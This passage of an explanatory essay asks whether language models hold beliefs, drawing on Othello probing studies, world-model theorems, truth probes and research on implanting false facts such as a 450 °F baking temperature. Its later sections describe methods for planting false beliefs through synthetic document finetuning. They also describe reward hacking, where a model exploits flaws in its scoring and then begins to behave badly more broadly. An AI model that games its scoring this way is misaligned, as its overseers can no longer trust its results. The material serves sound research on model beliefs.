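In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as A4, and was never given the board or the rules. It had to continue the list with a legal move, and in new games its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

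Memorising games could not explain this. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained a *probe*, a separate small program that predicts the position on the board from the network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The best probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so training had made the position much easier to recover.

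But the probe might have computed the position itself from traces of the moves in the activations. A simpler probe would be less able to do this, but Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which only add up weighted activations, did badly at classifying each square as black or white. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), later work found that simple probes succeed if they instead classify each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. The main paper in this later work is *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

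A probe could read the board from the network's activations even if the network did not use that information. To test whether it did, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed, say, a black disc in place of a white one, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because later layers drew on information that the edit had not changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. For another 1,000 edited positions that could not occur in any legal game, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

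The edited network is a kind of error case, since it makes moves that suit a disc that is not there. A disposition to go directly from a list of past moves to the next move cannot explain this, because the list has not changed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its internal board and then using it to find the legal moves. The internal board therefore links many possible histories to many possible moves, as Ana's mistaken idea about her keys linked what she had heard to what she did.

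Still, the researchers created the mistake, and the network, which continues lists of moves, has nothing that resembles a desire. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that they too learn the layout of the board, but this does not show what else the models could do with it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a harder test, in which researchers briefly retrain a network on new data and see whether it generalises according to the true state of the board. A network could pass the original test and fail this one if it could use its representation of the board only to find legal moves.

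### What a competent agent has to contain

The Othello network happened to develop an internal representation of the board. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a sufficiently capable agent could avoid developing a representation of its environment. Measures of goal-directedness infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and an assumption about what information it has. Richens and colleagues instead use the agent's behaviour and goals to infer how its environment works.

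Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, its rules do not change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and does not act at random.
- We can set it goals that consist of up to *n* sub-goals in order, or of a choice between such sequences.
- Its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.25, this agent succeeds at least 60% of the time.

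By a *world model*, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that the agent's policy determines such an estimate, *P̂*, whose error has a limit:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The proof works much like the bet that distinguished the two women with umbrellas. Suppose a door opens on 70% of a delivery robot's pushes, and an experimenter wants to find this figure from the robot's policy. She tells the robot to push the door ten times, returning to the same spot after each push. The robot succeeds if it first turns its lights on and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it leaves its lights off and the door opens more than *r* times.

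A robot that does as well as possible will choose the more likely option. If *r* is 6, it leaves its lights off, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. If *r* is 7, it turns them on, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. The robot switches between these two values only if the door opens on about 65% to 74% of pushes. So the experimenter learns roughly how often the door opens from the value of *r* at which the lights go on. More pushes would narrow the range.

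A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place, but longer goals reduce the resulting error. If *P* is 0.7 and the robot achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.09 when *n* is 100 and at most 0.03 when *n* is 1,000. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered the environment with a small average error.

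The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. A robot that only has to get through one of two doors on its next move needs to know which is likelier to open, and it will make the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent pursues its goals perfectly. A vending machine has only one thing to do when it receives a coin, so it can do without a world model.

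*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. The assumption that the agent is competent is harder to drop. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent is not competent in its real environment, an observer can construct a different environment in which the same policy would look competent. The recovered model may then be only a rationalisation of what the agent does.

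### Why a world model is less than a belief

This theorem does not rule out explaining capable agents by dispositions alone, because it is about the agent's policy, and a policy is a list of dispositions. A huge table with an entry for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem if the entries were good enough. An astronomer could work out a good deal about the moon from a long table of tides, but nobody would say that the table has beliefs about the moon. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) similarly limits a related result to how much information an agent must contain, not what form that information takes.

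However, such an agent is unlikely to be built as a table. With 20 states, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten states that the agent might have to follow. A system that had to learn each one separately would never finish, so one that copes with unfamiliar sequences has probably learned something the sequences have in common. This argument is a reason to look for a shared state inside the agent, but it is not part of the theorem.

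A false belief can explain why an agent acts as it does, but the recovered model also leaves no room for this kind of error. The method relies on the agent's success to find out how the environment really works. If the door now opens on 20% of pushes but the robot still acts as if it opened on 70%, the robot will fail at many of its goals and the theorem will no longer apply. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers the agent's "subjective world model", which may be wrong. This variant assumes that the agent has such a model and mostly acts on it, which is close to assuming that it has beliefs.

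The world model also covers only what would happen if the agent took some action, whereas Ana was wrong about where her keys were at that moment. In the original theorem, the agent always sees the current state, so it can't be wrong about it.

### Looking for truth in a language model

We can ask a language model what it believes, but it may just repeat what people tend to say. We cannot easily use bets to check, because the model has no use for the winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose examining a model's activations to see whether they mark statements as true or false and whether the model uses those marks when producing text.

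In an earlier attempt, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original data but not in general.

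Burns and colleagues had instead looked for marks that were consistent, so that a statement and its negation did not both count as true. This approach also proved fragile, because many other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are about as consistent as truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that no single test is enough, and set four conditions for calling an inner state belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

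- *Accuracy*: the marks are mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: they respect logic and do not change when somebody rephrases a sentence.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading them works for cities, numbers and people's qualifications.
- *Use*: the model relies on them in deciding what to write.

They illustrate *use* with a model that recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers edit its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the mark. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested real models similarly, altering the activations that seemed to encode truth and checking whether the models' judgments of true and false changed. They also found signs that the direction of truth in the activations differs between positive and negative sentences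 about cities, which counts against uniformity.

The accuracy requirement doesn't exclude false beliefs, because it applies only to the questions we use to find the marks. We can interpret a speaker of an unknown language in the same way, starting with what she says about whether it is raining and discovering her mistakes about economics later. The uniformity requirement is more open to objection, because a model could keep track of truth in a different way for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but they impose the requirement partly because scattered marks would be no use to researchers. They also accept that many accounts of belief do not require inner representations.

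### Sixteen questions about one patient

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) return to behaviour. They gave models the records of patients who might have chronic kidney disease and asked about each patient in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for the probability of disease. Others asked whether to accept a bet, or whether to order a test, sometimes with an instruction about how bad it would be to miss a case. They also used games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who has a hidden role, and predictions of the results of social science experiments. Each area had 500 cases.

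They then tried to explain all of a model's answers about a case with one number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. To test this, they estimated the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For capable models, the predictions remained accurate when the kind of instruction or the subject was new.

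Smolin and Wilder found no detectable improvement when they used two numbers instead of one to predict the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the answers agree only because they all depend on the same medical record. A model with one disposition to give older patients high probabilities and another to order tests for them would show some agreement. But if separate dispositions responded to different parts of the record, two numbers should usually predict the answers better than one.

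In their instructions, Smolin and Wilder tell a model how bad it is to miss a case. This supplies something like a desire, so they can infer the belief from what the model chooses. They also restrict how the number may affect the answers, because a number that could affect them in any way could encode any behaviour.

Even a good prediction does not establish what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, then questioned several continuations of the same reasoning. They found that the inferred beliefs had changed meaningfully by then. It may therefore be better to attribute some beliefs to a particular run of the model than to the model itself.

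### Cakes at 450 degrees

Researchers can now test directly for the difference between a false belief, like Ana's about her keys, and a habit. They do this by giving a language model a false belief, or trying to. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false statements in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They compared three methods:

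- *Prompting* puts a persuasive account of the false statement in the model's instructions.
- *Mechanistic editing* changes the parts of the network that seem to store the fact.
- *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the statement for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then gave the model tasks that did not mention the statement. For the cake, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. A model with only a habit of writing "450" in recipes should do the last two tasks much as before. Mechanistic editing mostly failed to make models use the false statement in such tasks. Prompting and training on documents made them use it widely, though less often when it was absurd. A model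 trained to accept a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

A statement can influence many of a model's answers even if the model is only going along with it. Slocum and colleagues therefore told the models that someone had trained them on something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had another language model argue with the models over four turns. Models prompted with the false statement often gave it up, while models trained on documents asserting it mostly kept it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. More reasoning made little difference to another trained model, Qwen3-32B.

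The evidence from inside the models is mixed. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted statement as true and the real fact as false, whether the statement was implanted by prompting or by training on documents. Such a probe can therefore miss the difference between a claim that a model keeps asserting when challenged and one that it soon drops. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false statements and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell false from true. These probes detected most of the false statements. They missed those that documents had implanted about events after the model's original training, and three of the five about recent events before it. Detecting a false statement doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may be picking up other traces of the invented documents, which contain, for instance,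 more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence against separate dispositions is the variety of the documents. If some discuss bakery safety and others discuss ovens, training may instil a separate tendency for each topic. Slocum and colleagues found that variety was an important reason the method worked better than training on paraphrases of one account. But writing code is quite unlike reading textbooks, and a person who learned about cakes from many sources would also apply the information more widely.

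Resisting an argument is also an ambiguous sign of belief. A model that keeps to 450 °F whatever anyone says might be confident in what it has read, or it might have something more like Ana's half-asleep habit. A more informative test would be to persuade it that the right temperature is 350 °F and then ask again about the oven, the bakery and the budget. If its answers all came from one false belief, they should change together.

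### Belief on request

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted to try to make a model believe false statements without retraining it for each one. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false statements, putting a label with the relevant statement before each document. They then put a new false statement in the label and asked the model questions. An answer counted towards the "belief rate" only if it agreed with the statement and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentioned the label. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 statements and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

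These figures are harder to interpret as belief than Slocum and colleagues' results. The model held to the statement less firmly under questioning than a model trained on documents about that one statement. Sutradhar and Roger also acknowledge that when they rewarded the model for not mentioning the label, they were training it on the measure they were using. The model could therefore have learned to omit the label without coming to believe the statement.

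For this reason they also used the model's activations to estimate how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while it answered. These words came up much more in the original model when it was given a false statement in the label than in the retrained model. This counts against the idea that the retrained model was privately rejecting the statement, although a model could fail to reject a statement without believing it.

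*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) examined how an implanted statement affects what a model learns next. Language models sometimes learn to *reward hack*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn this can start to behave badly in unrelated ways, but telling them during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent it in advance, with documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models spoke favourably of reward hacking afterwards, but when they later learned to do it, they still began to behave badly in general.

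A model can say the right things about reward hacking without learning as it would if it really believed them. Jose and Stastny found that documents could steer later learning when they introduced a new association, but had unpredictable effects when the new association had to override an old one. Their case is less clear than the cake example, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgment. A person might also sincerely accept that statement and still pick up bad habits by cheating.

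### Three readings of the same results

On a *representational* reading, a model believes that cakes bake at 450 °F only if it has an inner state that represents this and guides what it does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) survey several theories of what makes an inner state a representation and argue that language models meet key conditions of each.

On an *interpretationist* reading, a model has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder take this formulation from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. It develops Dennett's intentional stance.

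On a *dispositional* reading, the model believes this if it has a wide enough range of the relevant tendencies. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that on some versions these include tendencies to have conscious experiences. A language model that feels nothing when it writes that it is surprised would then fit Schwitzgebel's stereotype less well than a person does.

The three readings agree about many cases and differ about others:

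| | Representational | Interpretationist | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It writes "450" in recipes and nowhere else** | No belief | No belief | No belief |
| **It acts on the false statement in every task, but from no shared inner state** | No belief | Belief | Belief, if the tendencies are wide enough |
| **It acts on the statement in some tasks and rejects it in others** | Perhaps two conflicting states | No single belief predicts everything it does | It partly fits the pattern |

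The last row describes a real result. One of Slocum and colleagues' models used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a text. The same difficulty arose when Ben drove towards the closed bridge.

Most of these differences are about what to call the results, and observing more behaviour would not settle them. All three readings are compatible with the model trained on cakes having more than a narrow habit. But the representational reading makes an additional prediction, which researchers could test by applying the method used on the Othello network to the cake model. They would look for a state in the model's activations that represents the baking temperature, and change only that state, to 350 °F. If one belief is behind the model's behaviour, the oven code, the safety advice and the maintenance budget should all change.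 If only the recipes changed, at least some of its wider behaviour would have come from separate dispositions.
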